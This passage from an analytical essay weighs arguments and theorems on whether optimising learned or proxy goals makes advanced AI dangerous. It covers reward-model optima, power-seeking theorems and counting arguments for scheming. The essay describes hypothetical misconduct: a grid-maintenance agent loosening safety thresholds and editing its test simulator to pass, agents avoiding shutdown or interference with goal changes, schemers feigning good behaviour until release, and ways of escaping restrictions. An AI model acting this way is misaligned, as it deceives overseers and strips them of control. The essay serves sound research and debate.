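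Grace replies that one could equally call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face, but programs that learn to generate faces almost never leave out the nose. She reproduces eight faces from the website This Person Does Not Exist, without picking the best ones, and they all look normal. A person who writes down human values from memory may leave out boredom, just as a child who draws a face from memory may leave out the nose. She thinks a machine that learned our values as well as these programs learn faces might carry them out better than she does.

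Nate Soares answered that he would like to see the *most* face-like image and doubted that it would look human. Some readers thought he had misunderstood how these programs work. The website uses a generator network, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator network, which learns to tell those images from real photographs. The generator produces an ordinary face when given the most probable random numbers, which are all zeros.

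But this is the generator's most typical output, and Soares was asking for whatever gets the highest score from a model that evaluates faces. Another participant explained the difference with essays. The most probable text from a language model may be one word repeated over and over. Someone who wants an excellent essay wants the one that scores highest for quality, not the most probable text or a typical essay. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the scoring still works for very unusual essays.

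Some invented figures show how the two tasks come apart. Suppose a generator almost always produces normal faces, which a classifier gives a score of 5. One time in a trillion it produces a patch of coloured static that happens to score 9. We can favour high scores by multiplying the probability *p*(*x*) of each image *x* by a factor that grows with its score *s*(*x*):

*p*(*x*) × *e*<sup>*k* *s*(*x*)</sup>

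Here *e* is about 2.718, and *k* measures how hard we push for a high score. Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump reweighted futures in much the same way. The static scores 4 points more than a face, so the odds of getting the static rather than a face are *e*<sup>4*k*</sup> to a trillion.

| Pressure *k* | Odds of static against a normal face |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain sampling) | 1 to a trillion |
| 5 | about 1 to 2,000 |
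| 7 | about 1.4 to 1 |
| 10 | about 235,000 to 1 |

The generator and the classifier are the same in every row. With no pressure, or even a fair amount, people who look at the results see only faces and may conclude that the classifier has learned what a face is. At a pressure of 7 they are more likely to see static. A maximiser corresponds to unlimited pressure, and it picks static every time, even if the generator produces static only once in a trillion trillion images.

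This doesn't prove that real classifiers score static higher than faces, but high accuracy on photographs doesn't rule it out, because a maximiser can choose any arrangement of pixels. Google's DeepDream program, released in 2015, altered pictures to activate an image-recognition network more strongly, and filled them with eyes and dog faces. One of Grace's defenders in the discussion conceded that it is very hard to build a classifier that withstands this kind of search. He thought her point still held, because she had claimed only that a learned model of faces doesn't leave out anything important.

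Developers of language models guard against the same problem. A common method trains the language model to score well on a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score if the language model strays too far from how it wrote before. With this penalty, the optimal language model follows the formula above, where *p*(*x*) is the probability of an answer before this training and *k* gets smaller as the penalty gets larger. The use of a penalty suggests that developers don't trust the reward model's highest scores.

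An agent also doesn't have to seek the maximum of its own concepts. One participant remarked that he isn't looking for the relationship that would most strongly activate his concept of an awesome relationship. Another expected that an image designed to maximally excite the face-recognising part of a human brain would also look fairly horrible. If so, human concepts have strange maxima too, but these cause people little trouble because people don't seek them out.

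This is a good objection to anyone who assumes that a machine with learned values must maximise a learned score. It is less comforting if the machine is meant to do something new. A penalty for unusual outputs works well for faces because a good face is a typical one, but a cure for a disease or a plan for a much better society would be unusual by definition. People are also excellent at judging faces but much worse at judging plans, so a plan could score well with a human judge, or with a network that imitates one, simply because its faults are hidden.

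### "Simple little words"

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky mocks the idea that "simple little words" can specify all the behaviour we want from an AI, and that we need only train a neural network on a few examples of good and bad things and connect it to a maximiser. He asks why nobody builds a chess program by training a network on winning and losing sequences of moves. He writes that people in the 1950s wrongly thought AI might be that simple.

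Sixteen years later, a reader pointed out that this now works. Language models have learned chess from records of games, and Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, uses a neural network to evaluate positions. The reader didn't think this affected the essay's main point, but another commenter, TurnTrout, thought it did, because the simple little words had turned out to work. He asked a language model about the molecular smiley face, and it gave the right answer.

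A defender of Yudkowsky replied that Yudkowsky would have predicted this. The defender argued that developers train language models to give answers that people rate highly, and that a model pursuing high ratings will condemn smiley faces whatever else it might do with more power. The reply assumes that the model is pursuing ratings, which TurnTrout denies. It is also hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's essay, where he wrote that the real problem was "one of communication" and that no training data we could give a young AI would fully convey a category such as "good". To know which answers people rate highly, a model must have learned a great deal about what people consider good. So the essay was too pessimistic about what machines would learn from examples, at least for cases like the smiley face.

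The molecular smiley face has therefore done badly as a prediction. Someone who took it as a forecast in 2008 would have expected a machine trained on human judgements to make mistakes that a child would notice, and ordinary language models don't make this one. The example is still valid as an existence proof, because a frozen recogniser with the wrong inductive bias is as possible now as it was then. Yudkowsky's argument about the perfect smile detector also still holds, since he assumes in it that the machine has learned the concept.

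Chess is an awkward example for both sides. Stockfish plays superbly, even though it combines a score learned by a neural network with something close to a maximiser, which searches millions of positions for the best line of play. By the logic of the table, that search should keep finding positions that the network wrongly rates as winning. Stockfish plays well partly because the search can look several moves past a highly rated position and find that it loses. The rules of chess also settle who has won. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so when its search led to a position that its network had overrated, it tended to lose, and further training corrected the score.

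The trainers of a smile-maximiser can label the smiles it produces while it is weak, but they can't correct its most extreme plans by trial and error. If it wired up everyone's face to produce smiles, they couldn't record the result as a failure and start again.

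## Theorems that extend the claim from one goal to almost all goals

Hibbard revised his goal for years, and someone found a bad optimum in each version, but the next version might still be a good one. Ruling that out would require a proof that covers goals nobody has proposed yet. Several researchers have tried to do this by proving theorems about whole classes of goals.

### Leaving out something people value

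In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of them. The person prefers more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so eventually the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The robot keeps raising its score on the goal it was given for as long as it can.

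Their example is a website that recommends content. The designer values the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four attributes can't total more than 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and diversity isn't easy either, so the goal includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose that the site starts with the invented figures in the first row and that no attribute can fall below zero.

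| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score on the goal | Value to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Part-way | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Optimum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The robot does a lot of good at first, but then leaves the designer worse off than before it started. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version, this happens whichever two attributes the goal includes.

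Their main theorem covers every goal that leaves out at least one attribute and rewards more of each attribute it mentions. For any level of value, however low, the robot will eventually push the value to the person below that level if two conditions hold. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than that level. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

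The first condition fails if the attributes are perfect substitutes. Suppose someone cares only about the total number of apples and oranges, which can't exceed ten. A robot that maximises apples may give up oranges, and even go into debt, to get more apples, but the total stays at ten. The condition holds if each extra unit of an attribute matters less than the last, which seems true of most things people value.

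The second condition determines how bad the result is. In the table, nothing can fall below zero, so the designer loses only 1.9 units of value. The robot could cause extinction only if the goal omitted something like breathable air and the robot were able to use it up. We can't learn from the theorem which real systems could do that.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that there are ways to avoid the loss. If the robot keeps every unmentioned attribute at its starting level, any gain in its score can be a gain for the person. But it is hard to make a robot protect a long list of things that nobody has mentioned. The person could instead update the goal from time to time. At the start, a little of the limited resource does seven times as much good when spent on revenue as when spent on diversity, so the person should ask for revenue and engagement. Once all four attributes reach 5, no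 further trade is worthwhile, and the person should stop the robot. Updating the goal works only if the robot does not waste resources, change the world faster than people can react, or interfere with their ability to change its goal. The machines in Bostrom's stories would do at least the last two. *Extinction Risks from AI* also warns that a system which keeps learning from human feedback may in effect be maximising people's long-term approval.

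A goal can also fail without leaving anything out. In a constructed example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy gives a large reward *M* for reaching the real goal and a small reward for an intermediate step that helps the agent get there. An agent that reaches the real goal must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state, which lowers its average reward. It can average *M*/20 by staying at the intermediate step, so it never moves on. This is another single example, so it supports the claim that some proxies fail but not that most do.

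### The grid-software agent

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent about human preferences to make it safe. In their example, an electricity company uses an agent to maintain the software that runs its grid. The company rewards the agent for keeping outages low and for writing code that passes regular tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent reduces outages by loosening the thresholds, then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes raise its score but also increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

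The company could forbid both tricks. Marklund and colleagues agree that a designer can usually patch a particular failure after identifying it, but they think there are far too many possible failures to exclude in advance. Loosemore's critic said much the same about the smiley faces and the dopamine drip, but Marklund and colleagues also have a theorem.

In their model, an outcome is everything the agent will observe, such as requests, incoming data and the logs from running code. The true reward is the value of each outcome to the designer, from −1 to 1. The proxy reward is what the agent maximises. Both are consequentialist, meaning they depend only on the outcome, whatever actions led to it. The agent knows how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The designer must choose the proxy beforehand, without knowing which outcomes the agent will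 be able to reach.

Marklund and colleagues then define two baselines. The *contemporary value* is the best average true reward that a policy can achieve if it contains no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. An untrained neural network that acts at random is a typical example. It would struggle to get a single code change accepted, so the grid would keep running much as it does under human management.

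The *primordial value* comes from the opposite combination, a fully informed agent with a meaningless goal. For example, a superintelligent robot that maximises the score an untrained network gives to its camera images would be extremely effective at achieving an outcome nobody asked for. Marklund and colleagues expect the primordial value to be close to zero and far below the contemporary value.

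They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, which can lie anywhere roughly between the two baselines. This definition is loose. If the present grid is worth 0.6 and the threshold is 0.59, slightly worse service counts as a catastrophe. Performance is also an average, so an agent that does perfectly in 49% of cases and produces nothing of value in the rest falls below a threshold of 0.5.

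### The bound in bits

Let *t* be the safety threshold. Let *b* be the baseline term, which is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that the agent with the meaningless goal obtains. Finally, let *a* be the attainability. For each outcome, take the chance that a capable agent trying to produce it would succeed, averaged over the environments it might be in; *a* is the highest of these chances. Theorem 1 says that if the agent's average true reward is at least *t*, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

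(1/*a*) × [*t* log<sub>2</sub>(*t*/*b*) + (1 − *t*) log<sub>2</sub>((1 − *t*)/(1 − *b*))]

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) term, in square brackets, measures how far apart the threshold and the baseline are. If a coin lands heads with probability *t*, the KL term is the average evidence, in bits, that each toss provides against the claim that the probability is *b*.

The factor 1/*a* arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. The proxy ranks all the outcomes, and the agent in effect goes down the ranking until it comes to one it can reach. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being reachable, the agent goes through about a million outcomes on average. So the designer has to fill roughly the top million places with outcomes that are good often enough, and filling each place takes about as many bits as the KL term.

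For a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.001, the KL term is 0.5 × log<sub>2</sub>(500) + 0.5 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.5/0.999), which is 4.48 − 0.50, or about 4 bits. The table shows the KL term for these and some other inputs.

| Baseline term | KL term | Attainability | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 bits | one in two | about 1.5 bits |
| 0.001 | 4 bits | one in a million | 4 million bits (half a megabyte) |
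| 0.001 | 4 bits | one in a trillion | 4 trillion bits (half a terabyte) |
| 2<sup>−1000</sup> | 499 bits | one in a million | 62 megabytes |
| 2<sup>−1000</sup> | 499 bits | one in a trillion | 62 terabytes |

Half a megabyte of text is about one novel, and half a terabyte is about a million novels. A reward model with 100 billion two-byte parameters takes up 200 gigabytes and can't hold more information than that. It therefore has ample room for the half megabyte that the second row requires, but not for the half terabyte that the third requires. The two rows differ only in attainability, since the agent's motives and the designer's skill are the same in both.

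So the strength of the theorem's conclusion depends on its inputs, which nobody has measured. The requirement is most sensitive to attainability. Lowering attainability from one in a million to one in a trillion raises the requirement by a factor of a million, while lowering the baseline term from 0.001 to 2<sup>−1000</sup> raises it by a factor of only about 125.

A designer who falls slightly short of the requirement may miss the threshold only slightly. But the theorem also applies to lower thresholds. With the second row's inputs, even an average true reward of 0.01 requires about 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes.

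For the grid agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of them. They seem to confuse the information needed to write out one particular log of the grid's future, which may well be terabytes, with the information needed to pick out *some* safe outcome. By their own analysis, the KL term depends on the second. If one log in a thousand is safe, ten bits are enough to pick out a safe one, however long the logs are. It would take a terabyte only if about one log in 2<sup>8,000,000,000,000</sup> were safe. The fraction could be that small if we count every possible string of characters as a log, because nearly all strings are gibberish. But most of the terabyte would then serve to rule out gibberish, which a language model already rarely produces.

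### When outcomes resemble each other

Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. An agent that learns that one outcome is terrible therefore learns nothing about an outcome that differs from it by a single character. Like the learner that treats every concept as equally likely, this agent cannot generalise, whereas real machines do.

The theorem also assumes that the outcomes people value are as likely to be within reach as any others. This is a strange assumption for a grid that already works. Marklund and colleagues allow ordinary *policies* to lead to good outcomes, which is why the contemporary value can be high, but a consequentialist objective can't refer to policies. "Carry on as before" is a very short description of a policy, yet describing all the outcomes it would lead to may take an enormous amount of information.

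Theorem 2 slightly relaxes the independence assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same true reward, and rewards are independent across groups. The bound has the same form as before, but attainability is now the chance that the agent can reach a group rather than a single outcome.

How much this helps depends on whether outcomes in the same group are within reach independently of one another. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being within reach. If these chances are independent, the agent has a 63% chance of being able to reach at least one outcome. With a KL term of 4 bits, the designer then needs only about 6 bits instead of 4 million. But if the outcomes are either all within reach or all out of reach, the designer still needs 4 million bits. Marklund and colleagues use the second assumption to argue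 that generalisation is unlikely to solve the problem. They call the assumption an extreme form of the natural idea that similar outcomes are about equally attainable.

The grid doesn't fit this assumption well. A complete log of the next ten years would include every day's weather, which the agent can't control, so the agent almost certainly can't produce any particular log. But the company doesn't care exactly when it rains. The group of all logs in which the lights stay on and nobody comes to harm includes logs for all kinds of weather, and a good agent can probably produce one of them.

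Marklund and colleagues could reply that such a broad group is hard to define, because every outcome in it must have the same true reward, and the lights might stay on because the agent has seized control of the company. This is a good reply, but it changes the problem: the designer now has to convey what counts as harm instead of listing millions of safe futures. How hard that is depends on how well machines learn human concepts, which the theorem doesn't cover.

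### A little optimisation

Marklund and colleagues find a more hopeful result if the agent doesn't maximise fully. Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' Law, starts with the default policies, the best ones someone could choose without any information. The agent picks one of these at random, but favours those with a high expected proxy reward. The formula is the same as the one for images of faces and static, with a number that sets how strongly the agent favours them. If some default policies are in fact better than others, then for any amount of information above zero, there is a proxy with no more information than that, and a value of that number, for which the average true reward exceeds the contemporary value.

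The gain may be tiny. If half the default policies are worth 0.4 and half 0.6, and the proxy is one-tenth true reward plus noise, average true reward initially rises by only 0.001 per unit of optimisation pressure. The proof also uses a convenient proxy, whose random noise doesn't favour bad policies over good ones. Real proxies may have systematic errors, as the outage count does when it consistently favours looser safety thresholds. So the theorem shows that limited optimisation of a poor proxy *can* help, but the designer must still find the right proxy and the right amount of pressure.

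This matters for the paper's boldest claim, that its results apply to any objective produced by modern industrial AI development. The claim is right in one sense, because the theorem applies to any fixed rule for scoring outcomes, however a company arrived at it. A company might reward its agent with software tests, a reward model trained on people's judgements, a written constitution or a mixture of these, and each gives such a rule.

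But the theorem applies to an agent that maximises the rule exactly, with full knowledge of its environment. Developers often stop training early or penalise a language model for straying too far from its earlier behaviour, and Marklund and colleagues list both practices as ways of limiting capability. Much of a language model's training isn't consequentialist either. The model first learns to imitate human writing, and Marklund and colleagues classify imitation as *deontological*, because it scores the agent's actions directly.

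Marklund and colleagues concede in their conclusion that companies often train a system, freeze its parameters and then deploy it, and that such a system is not explicitly optimising a consequentialist objective while people use it. It might still behave as if it were, and they leave it to future work to establish when frozen systems are safe. The theorem therefore applies to objectives that companies use now, but not yet to the systems they train with those objectives. If attainability is as low as Marklund and colleagues suppose, the theorem gives a reason to expect that many rewards now in use have terrible optima.

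### Extinction-level Goodhart's Law

According to Goodhart's law, when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovařík, van Merwijk and Mattsson formulate the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, which is that virtually any goal specification would result in human extinction if an agent pursued it to the extreme.

Kovařík and his co-authors call it weak because of the words "to the extreme". They distinguish it from a prediction that optimisation will cause extinction, and from a quantitative version that would estimate how much optimisation that would take. Someone who thinks the danger from AI is negligible could accept the weak version and add that no machine will ever optimise that hard. Kovařík and his co-authors take no position on whether the weak version is true. They ask what a mathematical model would have to include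 to help us decide.

To explain the idea, they imagine that Alice is about to launch a rocket pointed straight at the Moon. Bob objects that the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. Alice and Bob could settle this with a fairly crude model, as long as the Moon moves in it.

The argument under examination has four steps. First, people will specify their values imperfectly. Second, an agent with an imperfect goal has reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource. Third, enough disruption would kill us, since we depend on our surroundings to live. Fourth, restrictions won't hold a sufficiently powerful agent. For example, a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle could persuade a person to act for it, build a second robot outside the circle, or rub out the chalk.

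Each step requires the model to meet a condition, and Kovařík and his co-authors add two general conditions, which appear in the first and last rows below. They did not assess the 2026 theorem, which came later, so the table compares its model with their conditions.

| Condition | The model of Marklund and colleagues |
|---|---|
| The modeller tried to make it reasonably accurate. | Partly. It is about real AI development, but independent rewards are unrealistic. |
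| The things people care about are not basic elements of the environment. | No. Each outcome simply has a value. |
| The agent can alter or dismantle almost anything. | No. Outcomes have no parts. |
| Some outcomes represent human extinction. | No. Outcomes have only higher or lower rewards. |
| The agent has some way round restrictions: other agents or powerful forces that react to it, copies of itself, restrictions that are part of the environment, or effects that its designer didn't foresee. | Yes. The designer settles the proxy without knowing how the environment works. |
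| Experts could find near-optimal strategies and prove that they are near-optimal. | Yes, at least in simple cases. |

The story about the grid agent supports the claim much better than the theorem does. In the story, the agent can alter parts of the grid, and its environment includes the simulator that is supposed to restrain it. The mathematics includes none of these details and would be the same if the outcomes were numbered balls.

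This doesn't make the theorem wrong or useless, because Kovařík and his co-authors wrote their conditions for one particular argument, and Marklund and colleagues make a different one. The theorem by Marklund and colleagues supports the first of the four steps and quantifies how much information an adequate goal would need. It doesn't show whether an agent with an inadequate goal would dismantle its surroundings, or whether people would survive if it did. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model includes limited resources, which brings it closer to the second step, but it treats "well-being" as a basic quantity and so also fails the second condition.

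Kovařík and his co-authors suspect that any model that satisfies all the conditions would be too complicated to analyse. The real world satisfies every condition except the last. Experiments may not help either, because they might require building the machines whose danger is in question. They conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the risk, if there is one. They suggest splitting the argument into parts and studying each with a simpler model. The two theorems above are useful in roughly this way.

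### Theorems about seeking power

The second step of that argument is close to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) put in mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Suppose an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward can enter room A or room B and stay there, or shut down for good. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these three states. Staying on is best in four of them and shutting down in two.

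Turner and colleagues generalise this by counting how many rearrangements of the rewards favour each action. If the possible futures after one action include a copy of those after another, at least as many rearrangements favour the first action. Since a machine that has shut down has only one future, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown in many environments. Turner and colleagues define power as the average ability to achieve a range of goals. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state the agent can't leave has a power of 1/2, and a state from which it can choose between two such states has a power of 2/3.

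A later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raises the lower bound for avoiding shutdown in a toy environment from half of the rearrangements to three-quarters. It suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised these results. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that the theorems are about avoiding shutdown, while the usual argument for catastrophe needs agents that would go as far as disempowering humanity. He gives the example that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. An agent can also seek power, in Turner and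 colleagues' sense, in order to save whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad's best objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either we can make most agents harmless by offering them Dreamland, or a sensible agent would regard the sheep-counting states as much the same and not care how many there are. Thorstad sympathises with the second answer. But then the number of states an agent can reach by avoiding shutdown shouldn't impress us either. He also doubts that rearranging an agent's rewards reveals much about how the agent itself will behave, which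 raises the question of whether a result about most reward functions supports a claim about likely behaviour.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random sample from all possible desires, and still finds only weak tendencies. For any two options in a one-off decision, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more options, it is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. An option that could lead to any of four equally likely outcomes averages four random values, so its expected value varies only half as much as that of an option with one certain outcome. The certain option is therefore more likely to rank first, and also more likely to rank last. In one of Gallow's examples with three options, the probabilities of choosing them are 38%, 33% and 29%.

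Gallow also finds that the agent tends to preserve its desires and to choose options that leave it more choices later. He finds no general tendency to stay alive or acquire resources. For example, an agent that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by stockpiling anything. He concludes that these tendencies at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* similarly finds at least some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but concludes that the idea may not help much with prediction because we can't always say which of an agent's options gives it more power.

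Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that their theorems describe only optimal policies, and they expect future work to extend the theory to the policies that real systems learn. Marklund and colleagues likewise assume exact maximisation for their bound, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot never stops optimising. The theorems therefore generalise over goals, but each applies only to a certain kind of agent, and none shows whether training will produce one.

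## Whether "most possible goals are dangerous" makes a dangerous goal likely

Even if most possible goals would be disastrous in a powerful machine, developers might still end up with one of the others. Goertzel (2015), who works on building general AI, makes this point in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, a review of Bostrom's book. He divides what he calls the Scary Idea into three steps: many possible minds are far more powerful than ours and indifferent to us, the machines we build will be among them, and such machines will probably harm us. He finds the first step hard to dispute and the third hard to judge. He objects to the second because the arguments show only that it is possible, although staff at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) often called it highly probable or almost certain. They often said that a random mind from the space of possible minds almost surely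 wouldn't care about humans. Goertzel replies that a mind people have engineered and taught isn't random, and neither are its descendants.

He makes the same complaint about Bostrom, though he admits that Bostrom never calls doom probable in the book. He objects to the emphasis, for instance a chapter titled with the question of whether doom is the default outcome, when Bostrom argues there only that doom is plausible. He compares the orthogonality thesis to the fact that thermodynamics allows your head to turn into a three-headed robot chicken with a passion for Chairman Mao, which nobody worries about. He thinks the smile cases refute certain simplistic designs that give a machine an explicit score to maximise, but provide little evidence about machine intelligence in general. He has no better support for his own view that the odds of AI killing everyone are "not that high", which he presents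 as a subjective estimate.

### Garfinkel's objections

Garfinkel (2018) made a more specific case in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* and developed it in a 2020 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He first argues that the stories are hard to match to machine learning. In his version of the paperclip story, a factory owner receives a finished superintelligence with a slot for a goal and writes one down. Machine learning roughly reverses this order. Developers first choose a goal or some form of feedback, which then guides the system as it becomes more capable. They can also train nuanced behaviour that nobody knows how to specify, such as recognising a face or flying a helicopter.

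In the interview he added that Bostrom's machines take English sentences literally, and that he couldn't see what this corresponds to in machine learning. At the time, people trained systems by writing a reward function, labelling examples or collecting human ratings, not by typing "Make us smile".

This objection is partly out of date. A language model now acquires most of its abilities in general training before a user gives it a goal in English, so the goal does come last, as in the story. But the model usually interprets the goal much as a person would, not literally as the genie does.

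Garfinkel's next objection is that a system's goals and abilities develop together. Suppose a company wants a robot that cleans houses as well as a person does, but rewards it only for removing dust. Cushions are full of dust, so in simulation the robot soon learns to tear them up, which takes little intelligence. The developers see this and abandon the project, or at least change the reward, long before the robot can do anything worse. To get a useful cleaner, they have to find a better way to convey what people want from a clean house. A superhumanly capable dust-minimiser may therefore be possible, but developers won't produce one this way.

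This is a strong reply to the idea that companies will keep scaling up a system with an obviously silly goal. How widely it applies depends on when the flaw shows. The dust robot misbehaves while it is still weak, but Bostrom's machine, which is meant to make its sponsor happy, behaves well until it is strong enough to use electrodes, so its developers would see no reason to abandon it. The reply also depends on developers responding well to early warnings. If they just subtract points for damaged cushions, the robot may damage the carpets instead.

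### How a flawed system could get through

In some tasks, the damage is hard to see even after it has happened. An AI that plans cities could make mistakes that nobody notices for decades. If its developers reward it when officials approve its plans, it may learn to write persuasive plans, with no visible damage to alert the developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a small-scale version of this problem, an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them but were right no more often. This reply to Garfinkel explains why competent developers would keep rewarding the wrong behaviour.

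Another reply, raised in the interview, is that there may be an "unhappy valley" in which alignment methods work well enough for companies to deploy a system but not well enough to make it safe. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company releases a system only if it completes 10,000 test tasks without a serious failure, and that once released, it performs a million tasks a day.

| Failure rate | Chance of passing the test | Failures after release |
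|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | Practically zero | None, because the company doesn't release it |
| One in 100,000 | 90% | About ten a day |
| One in a billion | 99.999% | About one every 1,000 days |

A company that improves its methods enough to move from the first row to the second has made the world less safe, at least until it reaches the third. This mechanism, too, works without anyone being careless or stupid. But it predicts only that flawed systems will be in use, a much less severe outcome than paralysed faces. If each failure is a ruined cushion, the company will hear about it within a day and fix the robot. For the valley to lead to catastrophe, some failures must also be too large to undo.

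Someone could also build a narrow maximiser on purpose, out of malice or curiosity, but this alone shows only that a dangerous goal is possible. The builder would face the same difficulty as the company with the dust robot, since a crude reward is a poor way to produce a capable system. It would be easier to redirect a capable system that somebody else had trained. To claim that this danger is likely, we would need to know how many people would try, how well redirection works, and whether everyone else's systems could stop the resulting system.

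### The aeroplane windows

Garfinkel also uses an analogy to challenge the step from "most" to "probably". Each window on an aeroplane could be open or closed during a flight, and a single open window would be dangerous. An aeroplane with 100 windows has 2<sup>100</sup> combinations, about a million trillion trillion, and only one has every window closed. Nobody concludes that the next flight will probably have a window open, because engineers want the closed combination and build the aeroplane that way.

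We therefore learn almost nothing about the danger from the number of combinations, but knowing the engineers' intentions isn't enough either. Suppose each window independently has a 1% chance of coming open. Then all 100 stay closed on only 37% of flights, even if the engineers intended them to on every flight. If the chance is one in a million per window, all of them stay closed on 99.99% of flights. The difference comes from the reliability of the process, since there are 2<sup>100</sup> combinations in both cases.

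In the windows example, people can look, but nobody can yet inspect a large neural network and reliably tell what its goal is, so developers mostly have to judge its goal by its behaviour.

### The argument step by step

The reasoning that Garfinkel and Goertzel object to is a counting argument, an inference from what most possible systems are like to what ours will probably be like. It has three premises:

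1. Of all the goals an advanced AI could have, the great majority would be disastrous if a powerful machine pursued them.
2. Training will give the AI one of these possible goals.
3. The chance that training produces a certain kind of goal is roughly proportional to how many goals of that kind there are.

The argument's conclusion is that the AI will very probably have a disastrous goal. The smile and paperclip stories lend some support to the first premise, and the theorems about most goals support versions of it. Neither supports the third premise, which requires a probability measure, a rule that gives every set of goals a probability, with all goals together having probability 1. Training, rather than a count of possible goals, determines such a measure.

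Suppose there are 999 dangerous goals for every safe one, and that training is *w* times as likely to produce any particular safe goal as any particular dangerous one. The probability of a dangerous goal is then

999 / (999 + *w*).

| How strongly training favours safe goals (*w*) | Probability of a dangerous goal |
|---|---|
| 1 (no preference) | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 1% |

In all three rows, 99.9% of goals are dangerous. Training would need only about 17 bits of information to supply a factor of 100,000, and training data contain vastly more than that. However, the true ratio of dangerous to safe goals could be far more lopsided than 999 to 1, and some of the information in the data may have no bearing on the goal. And if there are infinitely many possible goals, as there are on most ways of describing them, "the great majority" has no definite meaning until someone chooses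 a measure.

One can consistently accept the first premise and reject the conclusion. The post *No Strong Orthogonality from Selection Pressure* similarly allows that a paperclip maximiser may be possible somewhere in the space of minds, but disputes a separate claim about what selection pressure leads to.

### A parody about arithmetic

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) attacks a version of the argument from a report by Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher. This version is about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later. A paperclip maximiser that posed as a helpful assistant until its release would be a schemer. The argument goes that a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well in training, while a schemer can have almost any goal, because behaving well for now would help with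 nearly all of them. So there are "more" schemers than non-schemers that score well, and, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope argue that if this reasoning were sound, neural networks couldn't learn to add. There are 100 million ways to pair two numbers between 0 and 9,999, and 19,999 possible sums. In a 2022 experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of these problems. A function that gets all 992 right can give any answer to the other 99,999,008, so there are 19,999<sup>99,999,008</sup> functions that fit the training data. One picked at random would get about one new problem in 19,999 right, but the trained network learned to solve new problems. The counting argument also suggests that larger networks should do worse, because they can represent more of the functions that fail on new problems, but in practice they usually do better.

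Networks can learn the bad functions. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for getting the training examples right and a separate set of examples wrong. The resulting networks scored almost perfectly on the training examples and below 53% on new ones, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% on new examples, although there were bad networks close to the one it found. So in this case, the existence of bad networks didn't make ordinary training likely to produce one.

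The parody seriously weakens any argument that moves straight from "many" to "likely". One participant in the later discussion under the essay gave a current example from the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, where the explanation for why an AI would steer towards anything other than what its developers trained it to steer towards is that there are many ways to perform well in training. There are also many ways to perform well in training on addition.

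Belrose and Pope are less convincing when they conclude that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Discrediting an argument for expecting scheming doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. They do offer some independent evidence, which is the right sort, but they only sketch it. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle sign that it could escape.

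Developers can detect a network that has merely memorised its training data by testing it on new problems, and as one reader noted, they have spent years learning how to prevent memorisation. The same test would not detect a schemer, because a schemer would do well on the new problems too.

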